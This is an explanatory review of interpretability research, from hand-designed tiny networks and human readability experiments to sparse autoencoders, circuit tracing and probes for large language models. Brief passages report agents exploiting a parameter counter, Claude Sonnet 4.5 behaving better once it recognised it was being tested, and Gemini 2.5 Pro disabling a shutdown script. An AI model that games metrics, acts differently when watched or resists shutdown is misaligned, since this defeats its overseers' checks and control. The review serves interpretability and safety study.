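Part of the difference arises because training has to find working weights by small steps from a random start, whereas a person can set them directly. In an earlier version with 75 parameters, only about one training run in ten succeeded. After Zarechnev gave the network many more examples with long carries, all three runs of a 74-parameter version succeeded.

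The rest depends on what counts as a parameter. A designer can move knowledge out of the parameters and into the architecture, where AdderBoard doesn't count it. AdderBoard also leaves out the waves that mark positions, and it counts a number used in several places only once. The creator of *TinyAdder*, a hand-set network with nine parameters, admits to "pushing the rules" because the code generates many weights from those nine numbers. Ganesan's agents went further and exploited flaws in the parameter counter in the session after the five-parameter design. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* describes a rival contest with stricter rules, which also count frozen parameters and most stored constants. The ratio of 57 to 5 therefore doesn't cleanly measure how much harder it is to learn addition than to write it down.

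AI systems can also set weights by hand in larger networks. Toumbourou (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to write code that set all 5,994 weights of a network for recognising handwritten digits, without fitting or searching. The model used techniques from before deep learning, when engineers designed filters by hand. Weights set this way have a purpose from the start, and the code that produces them records that purpose.

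Zarechnev shrank the trained adder partly by reading its weights. In one version, the digits lay on an ellipse whose two axes differed by only 0.5%, so he replaced it with a circle, which removed one parameter. In another, one row of the attention projection was almost zero, so he removed it. Retraining with the change built in is a good test of such a reading, because accuracy will drop if the discarded part mattered.

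But the weights were not always a reliable guide. When two of the matrices were made identical, the network learned a new solution that worked just as well, although they had looked so different that the change seemed bound to fail. The final version uses the same ten numbers to supply the values for attention, to complete the hidden layer and to choose the output digit. This reduces the number of parameters but makes each of the ten harder to interpret, since it has more than one use. The account of carrying is also unsettled. Zarechnev describes it in one place as looking ahead at the input digits and in another as using the digits already written.

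## What people can do with a model they can read

Designers usually decide for themselves whether a model is readable. Some researchers have instead tested readability by showing models to other people and measuring what those people can do with them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four such experiments with 3,800 online participants in total.

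### Apartment prices

Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway. One version of the model used all eight facts as inputs, and the other used only two:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Some participants saw an open model, with its weights and calculation, and others saw a black box that gave only the predicted price. The rounded predictions of the two versions agreed on all but one test apartment, so differences in participants' behaviour came almost entirely from how the model was presented.

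In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Another group worked without a model. The results differed between the three skills that the experiment measured:

- **Predicting the model's output.** People who saw the open model with two inputs made the smallest errors. Those who saw the open model with eight inputs made the largest, so showing the weights did not help when there were many of them.
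- **Following good advice.** On the ten ordinary apartments, participants would have done better on average by copying the model than by adjusting its predictions. But people with the open two-input model stayed no closer to its predictions than people with the eight-input black box.
- **Noticing large mistakes.** One test apartment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-input formula prices it at $1,516,000, compared with $816,000 if it had one bathroom. People who saw the weights corrected this prediction less than people who saw only the price.

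The other experiments changed the procedure to find out why openness had done harm.

| Experiment | Participants | Procedure | Effect of openness on correcting large mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | As described above | Harmful for the three-bathroom apartment |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match typical US prices | Harmful for the three-bathroom apartment |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants estimated every price before they saw the model | No clear effect |
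| 4 | 800 | No guessing of the model's output; half the participants saw a warning about unusual apartments | Harmful without the warning, no clear effect with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people overlook the unusual number of bathrooms because the weights overload them with information. They also considered anchoring, since participants in the first two experiments could see their guess of the model's output when they gave their final estimate. The fourth experiment removed that guess and the harm remained, so this kind of anchoring can't be the whole explanation. But the evidence for overload is indirect. The warning told people which feature to take into account, so it could have helped them whatever caused their mistakes.

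### Working through a model by hand

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) tested simulatability, which Lipton defined as a person's ability to step through the whole calculation. Participants worked out a model's yes-or-no answer for one input, then gave its answer after a small change to that input. Each person did this for a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with three units in each hidden layer. For the last two, a worksheet listed every multiplication and addition. The table gives the results for the 930 people who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried their best.

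| Model | Correct on the first input | Correct after the change | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% in each of the first two columns. The 54% for neural networks is not reliably better than guessing, even though the network in the published example has only two inputs and 25 parameters. For the second question, participants could see their earlier calculations but had no worksheet for redoing them. They had to judge how a change would pass through the network, which is closer to understanding it than filling in blanks is.

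Slack and colleagues also counted the operations each calculation required. In one tree, an answer five levels down took 17 operations and one ten levels down took 32. People took longer as the number of operations rose, and some spent more than half an hour on a neural network. According to the paper's abstract, accuracy also fell, but the trend was clear only for decision trees. The neural networks all needed more operations than the logistic regressions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a model's size from that of its type.

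### Weights or rules

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested whether people understand a model better through weights or through rules. They trained small neural networks to classify wines and mushrooms from six inputs. They then showed participants a simpler stand-in fitted to each network, either a logistic regression with three or six weights or a small decision tree, rather than the network's own weights. On the examples they used, the stand-in agreed with the network 90% of the time.

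The 340 participants predicted the network's answers, sometimes with the stand-in on screen and sometimes from memory. With the rules on screen, they were right 75% of the time for wine and 79% for mushrooms, but from memory both figures fell to 64%. People who had learned the weights did about equally well with and without them on screen. Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that weights are easier to remember. The wine results support this, since the weights group scored 72% from memory. For mushrooms, that group scored only 66% even with the weights on screen, so the weights may have been of little use there.

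Participants found it harder to flip the network's answer by changing one input. For wine, they succeeded in 44% of attempts with weights and 27% with rules. Using six weights instead of three made no significant difference in either task. In the apartment experiments, more inputs made the open model harder to predict, but those participants had to estimate a price, which requires more precision than a yes-or-no answer.

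Another 300 people failed a comprehension test and did not take part. The results therefore describe only about half of the people who tried.

### Seeing more than the model shows

People can also draw conclusions that a model doesn't support. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) studied this with 200 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Participants saw information about a logistic regression or a decision tree that predicted the risk of a disease, then judged statements as true, false or impossible to infer.

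When participants saw the model itself, as an equation with its weights or as a tree, only 50% correctly judged a statement that could be checked using the model alone. A bar chart of the inputs' importance raised this to 68%, and a map of how the prediction changes with two inputs raised it to 85%.

The easier displays also misled more people. The importance chart for the logistic regression showed the absolute size of each weight, so it didn't show whether raising an input would raise or lower the risk. Many participants still accepted or rejected the claim that raising two of the inputs would raise the risk. People who made this kind of mistake were more confident than people who recognised that they couldn't tell, both with the chart and with the model itself.

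### What the experiments leave out

These experiments measure what people can do with an unfamiliar model in about an hour, so they provide little evidence about experts who use one model for months. There is some evidence on experienced readers. *NODE-GAM* (2021) cites a clinical study by Hegselmann and colleagues in which doctors could interpret generalized additive models, which add up one curve for each input. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested a related kind of model on 25 people, 13 of whom rated themselves advanced or expert. Participants answered 83% of the warm-up questions correctly, but the comparison with an older model is weak because the study was small and everyone saw the new model first.

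Someone can simulate a model correctly and still misread what its weights imply about the world, for example when one of the inputs is a suppressor variable. Similarly, the apartment model with eight inputs had a negative weight on the total number of rooms, which offset that input's overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think some participants may have taken the negative weight for an error.

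No study seems to have tested whether people can read a kernel width. Wilson, Dann and colleagues (2015), in *The Human Kernel*, instead inferred kernels from the way people extend a curve. Honda, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Expected Uncertainty Reduction (B-EUR) Model*, had people explore hidden curves generated with different length-scales. Participants enjoyed curves with intermediate length-scales most, but they never had to interpret the length-scale itself. So it is unknown whether readers would mistake a narrow width for a large effect, or think a width shows the direction of an effect even though it has no sign.

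The most closely related evidence comes from prototype networks, which classify an image by comparing its parts with stored parts of training images. As in a kernel-averaging network, the explanation for a prediction is that the new case resembles known ones. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), people compared the matched parts for several such networks and, even for the best network, judged only 43% of the matches to be close in meaning. These networks measure similarity between features that are computed by many layers and that people can't see. A kernel over a few named inputs avoids that problem, but its measure of similarity may still differ from the reader's.

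### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people should use readable models for decisions like granting bail or choosing a medical treatment. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) mainly criticizes the practice of building a black box and then fitting a second model to explain it.

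If a model built to explain a black box always matched it, the explanatory model could replace the black box, so any explanation worth having alongside the black box must sometimes be wrong. One that agrees with the black box 90% of the time, like the stand-ins for the wine and mushroom networks, is wrong 10% of the time, and the reader doesn't know when. Even perfect agreement would not show that the two models use the same inputs. If race correlates with age and criminal history, a rule based on race may imitate a model that uses only age and criminal history.

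Rudin also denies that readable models are usually less accurate when the inputs are meaningful quantities in a table. The main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. A list of three rules, based on age, sex and the number of past offences, was about equally accurate on data from a Florida county. The short list is also easier to use correctly. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. A judge who reads the rules can also see that they omit the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS omits it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

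Rudin expects many problems to have a readable model because the set of models with almost equal accuracy, called the Rashomon set, is often large enough to include a simple one. Rudin therefore suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs as well. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

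The evidence on accuracy is mixed. In the tests of SparXnet, logistic regression matched XGBoost at predicting recidivism but was far behind on credit risk. The proposed ban allows for this because it applies only where a readable model does equally well. Rudin also accepts that readable models can take more expertise and computation to build, and that some applications might need a black box, though Rudin had not worked on any that did.

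### Misreading, disagreement and who benefits

One reply to Rudin is that people may misread a readable model. Half of Xuan and colleagues' participants did so with the whole model in front of them, and people in the apartment experiments were worse at correcting large mistakes when they could see how the model worked. Rudin's own example of a readable image model is a prototype network. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested two such networks and two other methods with nearly 1,000 people. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When they used the explanations to pick the correct prediction out of four, they were right only about 40% of the time.

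These results are evidence against the assumption that a readable model will automatically improve its users' decisions. They are weaker evidence against Rudin's main argument, which compares a readable model with a black box plus an explanation, because the black box in the apartment experiments came with no explanation. A study by Kaur and colleagues, which *NODE-GAM* also cites, comes closer to that comparison. People answered questions more accurately and more confidently with an additive model than with SHAP explanations, although Xuan and colleagues' results show that people can be confident when they are wrong.

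A second difficulty is that several readable models in a Rashomon set may support different conclusions. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) gives an example in which additive models fitted to the same data lead to different conclusions about whether the data contain racial bias. Each model shows exactly how it makes its predictions, but a reader who sees only one could draw a false conclusion about the data. Rudin sees the variety as an advantage, because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. That is a reasonable way to choose a model to use, but the chosen model may still describe the world incorrectly.

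Readability may also help developers more than users. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their trick apartments by using the weight of $350,000 per bathroom to work out where the model would fail. Their participants saw the same weight but mostly didn't use it that way. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes how someone who finds an implausible curve in an additive model can redraw it, which directly changes the model's predictions. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York's power grid, where switching algorithms changed performance by at most 1%, while readable models helped the team find errors in the data and make much larger improvements.

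This is still a reason to prefer readable models, since users benefit when developers find errors. But a person facing a bail decision needs to check one score rather than improve the model. Slack and colleagues describe a defence lawyer who wants to verify a client's risk score and argue about how it would change if one fact were different. Their participants did both correctly for 64% of decision trees and 46% of logistic regressions. Even with a readable model, then, the lawyer would be wise to have someone check the calculation.

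## How this compares with interpreting large models

A large language model has billions of weights, and its design gives none of them a meaning. Researchers therefore usually study its activations, the numbers that its units produce while it processes a particular text.

A single unit's activation is rarely interpretable either, because most units respond to several unrelated things. Researchers attribute this partly to superposition, in which a layer represents more features (properties of the text, such as its language or whether a bracket is open) than it has units, so the features have to share units.

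For example, two units can represent three features if each feature has its own direction in the plane:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

When only feature 2 is present, the activations are (−0.5, 0.87). The first unit would also have the value −0.5 if only feature 3 were present, so its value alone is not enough to distinguish the two features. The values of both units together identify the feature.

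### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns such directions from examples. It takes in the activations x of one layer, computes a strength aᵢ for each of many possible features, and rebuilds the activations from them:

a = f(Wx), x̂ = Σᵢ aᵢ dᵢ

The function f sets negative or weak strengths to zero. Training adjusts W and the directions dᵢ to bring x̂ close to x while keeping few features active.

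In the example, let the rows of W be the three directions and let f be ReLU. When only feature 2 is present, the dot products are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, so the strengths are 0, 1 and 0, which is correct. When features 1 and 2 are both present, the strengths are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the reconstruction is half as large as it should be. The method therefore depends on few features being active at once.

A person or a language model labels each feature by looking at texts that activate it. To check the whole set of features, researchers put the rebuilt activations back into the model and measure how much worse it predicts text. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, in which an autoencoder with 16 million features replaced a single layer of GPT-4. The modified model predicted text no better than GPT-4 after 10% of its training compute.

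The features also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the model, such as the autoencoder's size. A larger autoencoder often splits a broad feature into several narrower ones. More training data may not make the features consistent. The main finding of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is that an autoencoder can work well without having reproducible features. In one comparison, ten times as much data raised the share of the model's performance that the autoencoder preserved only from 97.2% to 97.7%.

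Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and then deprioritized them. The team had expected classifiers built on a few readable features to handle unfamiliar data better, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that this expectation was mostly wrong. Using the features to remove knowledge from a model also worked poorly. The team still considers autoencoders powerful for finding things nobody was looking for, such as a feature that tracks whether the model knows facts about a person or place.

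### Attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder shows what a layer represents, but not how the model computes one feature from another. Transcoders are meant to show how. A transcoder takes the input to an MLP layer, the part of a transformer that processes each token separately, and predicts the layer's output using sparse features. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

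At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders to draw a graph of how a model processes one prompt. They replace the MLPs with transcoder features, keep the original attention patterns fixed, and add "error nodes" for everything the features fail to reproduce. The influence of feature s on feature t is then simply

A = aₛ wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of feature s and wₛₜ is the weight between the two. A feature's total input is the sum of these influences, so each feature works like a single neuron whose inputs have labels.

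Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections can remain. Analysts then group related features by hand.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. The graph also showed a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

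The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its predictions on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected those for naming a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Changes in the answer are the best evidence here, because the method guarantees some of the predicted effects on internal features.

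Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They also don't show why the model attends to one token and not another, because the method takes the attention patterns as given.

More recent graphs are still incomplete. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained a transcoder on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters and 36 layers. It uses 360 features per token and leaves 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, or roughly 40% in the hardest middle layers. They scored its graphs on 100 prompts in two ways:

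- **Completeness** is the share of a node's direct input that comes from readable nodes, averaged over the graph. It was 0.902.
- **Replacement** is the share of the influence on the output that an analyst can follow back to the prompt through features alone. It was 0.617.

The second score is lower because losses accumulate along a path. If 90% of the influence is readable at each of five steps, only about 59% is readable from start to finish. Using larger transcoders helps only gradually. Doubling the number of features reduced the unexplained variance by about 11%. If that trend continued, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features.

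The parts of a graph that people read may explain less than the scores suggest. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a study in which researchers interpreted smaller circuits than the ones they had scored. The smaller circuits had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition is the closest counterpart to reading the weights of a small network. It splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple parts:

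W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

Part c multiplies U_c by the input's component along V_c and adds the result to the output. The eigenvectors of a precision matrix split that matrix in a similar way, but they have to be perpendicular, so there can't be more of them than inputs. The parts here can outnumber the rows and columns of the matrix they add up to, which allows for superposition.

Bushnaq and colleagues train an additional network to predict which parts the model needs at each token. The decomposition should need as few parts as possible, and removing any combination of the unneeded parts, wholly or partly, should leave the output almost unchanged. Without this second requirement, the method could create a separate part for every training example. Each part would reproduce one output perfectly, but together they would form a lookup table that reveals nothing about how the model works. The requirement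 rules out such parts because switching on several of them at once would spoil the output.

They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 parts were in use, with an average of 205 at each token. In one attention layer, two parts together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The table shows how well the model predicts with various parts switched on. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it predicted equally well.

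| Parts switched on | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed parts, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed parts only | 2.94 | 12% |
| Needed parts only, with a stricter cutoff | 3.02 | 8% |

The supposedly unneeded parts therefore still affect the model's output. An automated search for harmful combinations of them showed this more clearly. After 20 search steps, the model's predictions differed from the original by 0.83 on a standard measure (the KL divergence), and after 160 steps they differed by 25, which means the output was completely different. Bushnaq and colleagues don't demand full robustness, because a thorough search can exploit harmless noise, but they can't yet say how much robustness is enough.

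Readable parts make it possible to edit a model deliberately. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decomposed only the computation behind chosen inputs. In a 12-layer model, they found parts specific to each of two conventional Python phrases, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", and swapped the output directions U of two pairs. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and behaved almost the same on most other text. The decomposition was not trained to produce this result, so it is good evidence that the parts do what the researchers thought. But these are short memorised phrases, and the model is only about the size of the smallest GPT-2.

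### Probes and recursive feature machines

Researchers use probes for a narrower purpose, to test whether a model's activations contain information about a concept chosen in advance. A linear probe is usually a logistic regression on one layer's activations. For the four-layer model above, whose layers output 768 numbers per token, it would have 769 parameters. It is fitted to activations from texts with and without the concept, and returns a score and a direction.

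*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compares three ways to find the direction:

- subtract the average activations without the concept from the average with it;
- use the weights of a logistic regression;
- train a recursive feature machine to predict the label, and take the leading eigenvector of its average gradient outer product.

Logistic regression weights are a filter, so they are better suited to detecting the concept than to describing how the model represents it. The difference between the average activations for the two labels works like a pattern because, with labels of 0 and 1, it equals the covariance of each activation with the label divided by the label's variance.

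For 768 activations, the recursive feature machine's matrix has 295,296 distinct entries, which researchers reduce to one direction with 768 entries. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* trains recursive feature machines at every layer and combines their results to detect a concept.

Researchers check a probe on new texts, and they check a direction by adding it to the activations or subtracting it. Anthropic used subtraction before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its tests had found no misaligned behaviour, but the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for "this is an evaluation", the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. DeepMind's team points out in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

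Neel Nanda, who leads that team, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that probes are "really simple, really boring" but work. Because they are so simple, a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not how the model computed it or, without a further test, whether the model uses it.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained transformers to be easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each unit has only a few connections. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept started at 100% and fell gradually, reaching about 1 weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also limited the share of units active at once to about 1 in 4.

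The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. To find each circuit, they froze as many units as possible at their average activation while keeping the loss on the task below a target. The sparse models' circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those of ordinary ("dense") models that predict code equally well.

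One task is to end a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that began it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In an early layer, one unit detects any opening quotation mark. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head uses the first unit as a key, so the final token attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the value of the second unit, which determines the closing mark.

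Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head gives all tokens nearly equal weight, as a kernel-averaging network with a very wide kernel would, so it computes the average number of open brackets per token. A later head tests whether this average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

The circuit's weakness is that its average shrinks as the input gets longer. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.10, but among 100 tokens they give 0.02, which is less than the 0.05 from one bracket among 20. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would close long nested lists incorrectly, and it did. Dense models with similar abilities made the same mistake. This is one of the strongest results for any method in this section, because the researchers used the circuit to predict a failure they had not yet seen.

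Freezing everything outside a circuit preserved performance on its task, and removing the circuit severely damaged performance. The researchers gave detailed readings for only three tasks, which they chose because the tasks looked simple, and each reading took about a day of work. The bracket circuit also has many connections to the rest of the network that its short description leaves out.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Increasing the total size while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. This was still true in November 2026, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

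Since the method takes too much compute to use on the most capable models, the researchers also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model and "bridges" that translate activations between it and an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect.

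Later, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examined individual weights by setting one at a time to zero and recording which predictions changed. A language model then wrote short rules for when each weight matters, such as "after a word for speaking". To pass, a rule had to account for at least 75% of the weight's effect on new text, and the cases it excluded could account for no more than 25%.

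| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model of Python code | 15% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model of simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

Sparsity helps, but most of the remaining weights in the sparse models still have no short description. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, whereas the formula for a kernel width gives the width's exact effect.

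*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes larger sparse models with about 416 million parameters, trained to suggest steps in computer-checked proofs. Up to 90% of their weights are zero, which leaves about 42 million nonzero weights in the sparsest, so they are far less sparse than OpenAI's sparsest models. As the title indicates, conclusions about their circuits depend on how researchers extract and compare those circuits.

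### Small and large networks compared

| Question | Small network with designed parameters | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the meaning? | The designer, before training | An analyst or another AI model, after training; for a probe, whoever labels the texts |
| Is the reading unique? | The role of each parameter is fixed, but the data may not determine its value | Different runs or settings can give different parts |
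| How much behaviour does it account for? | All of it, if the reader also has the stored examples | Some of it, and often only for one prompt or task |
| What does a failed reading look like? | A wrong conclusion about the data or the world | A wrong or incomplete account of the computation itself |

Probes come closest to the small networks on the first point, because the researcher chooses the concept before training. But the probe's meaning depends on how the texts are labelled. If the texts labelled "deceptive" are longer than the others, the probe may detect length instead of deception.

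Parameter decomposition does better than transcoders on one aspect of uniqueness, the number of parts it uses. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed up to eight times as many parts, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used nearly all the features they were given. But the parts themselves still vary between runs. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that when two full decompositions of the same model start from different random values, the best-matching parts have an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, where 1 means identical directions. Their targeted version was more consistent. Of the 77 parts it found for the two import phrases together, 69 had a strong match when they decomposed the phrases separately.

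Different kinds of failure call for different checks. Someone who mistakes a narrow kernel for a strong effect has the formula right, and can find the error by removing the input and measuring the change in accuracy. An attribution graph's labels and connections may look convincing even if the original model works differently. Only an experiment on the original model can reveal this, and the experiment may miss a second mechanism that takes over when the first is disabled. Competing explanations of tiny logic networks raise the same difficulty, but researchers can at least test every input to those networks.

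### Complete understanding or practical use?

In late 2025, DeepMind's team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on "proxy tasks", tests with a clear result on today's models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several reasons. Complete reverse-engineering still seems far away, and the useful results so far came from very incomplete understanding. Researchers can also fool themselves when they optimise a measure such as reconstruction error, because nobody knows how much a given improvement matters. In a comparison by Zhuo and colleagues, for example, the transcoder with the worst reconstruction error had the second-best replacement score.

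The team recommends trying the simplest methods first. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. After they stated clearly that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they never had to examine its activations.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues that the field has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding extremely complex ones. Language models can easily do the tasks that the AlgZoo networks perform, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model fully should be able to explain these networks first. DeepMind's team is wary of such small models because their quirks may not carry over to advanced systems, and it expects researchers who use them to give a convincing reason.

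OpenAI's researchers also take the ambitious side, though the online summary of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* calls their approach "a very ambitious bet". They hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3 and to look for the same circuits in dense models. They also accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

A critic in the discussion of DeepMind's post objected that nobody could have planned the most important scientific breakthroughs by asking what they would be useful for. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks the field already has too many curiosity-driven projects because researchers enjoy them. Members of the team disagree about the right balance.

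The history of sparse autoencoders supports the case for practical tests, since years of improvement on internal measures did not make them better than simple methods at several useful tasks. But proxy tasks can mislead too. The team itself gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now", which would do very well on a test made of such statements but fail against real deception. Proxy tasks also reveal little about failures too rare to appear in any test, the kind ARC most wants to predict.

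ARC and DeepMind agree on more than their debate suggests. ARC's test compares an estimate of a network's accuracy with the result of sampling, so it has a clear numerical outcome, as a proxy task does. The two sides disagree mainly about which networks to test, and each choice currently has a drawback. Nobody has passed ARC's test on its 432-parameter network, and success on today's models, which DeepMind prefers to test, may not carry over to later ones.
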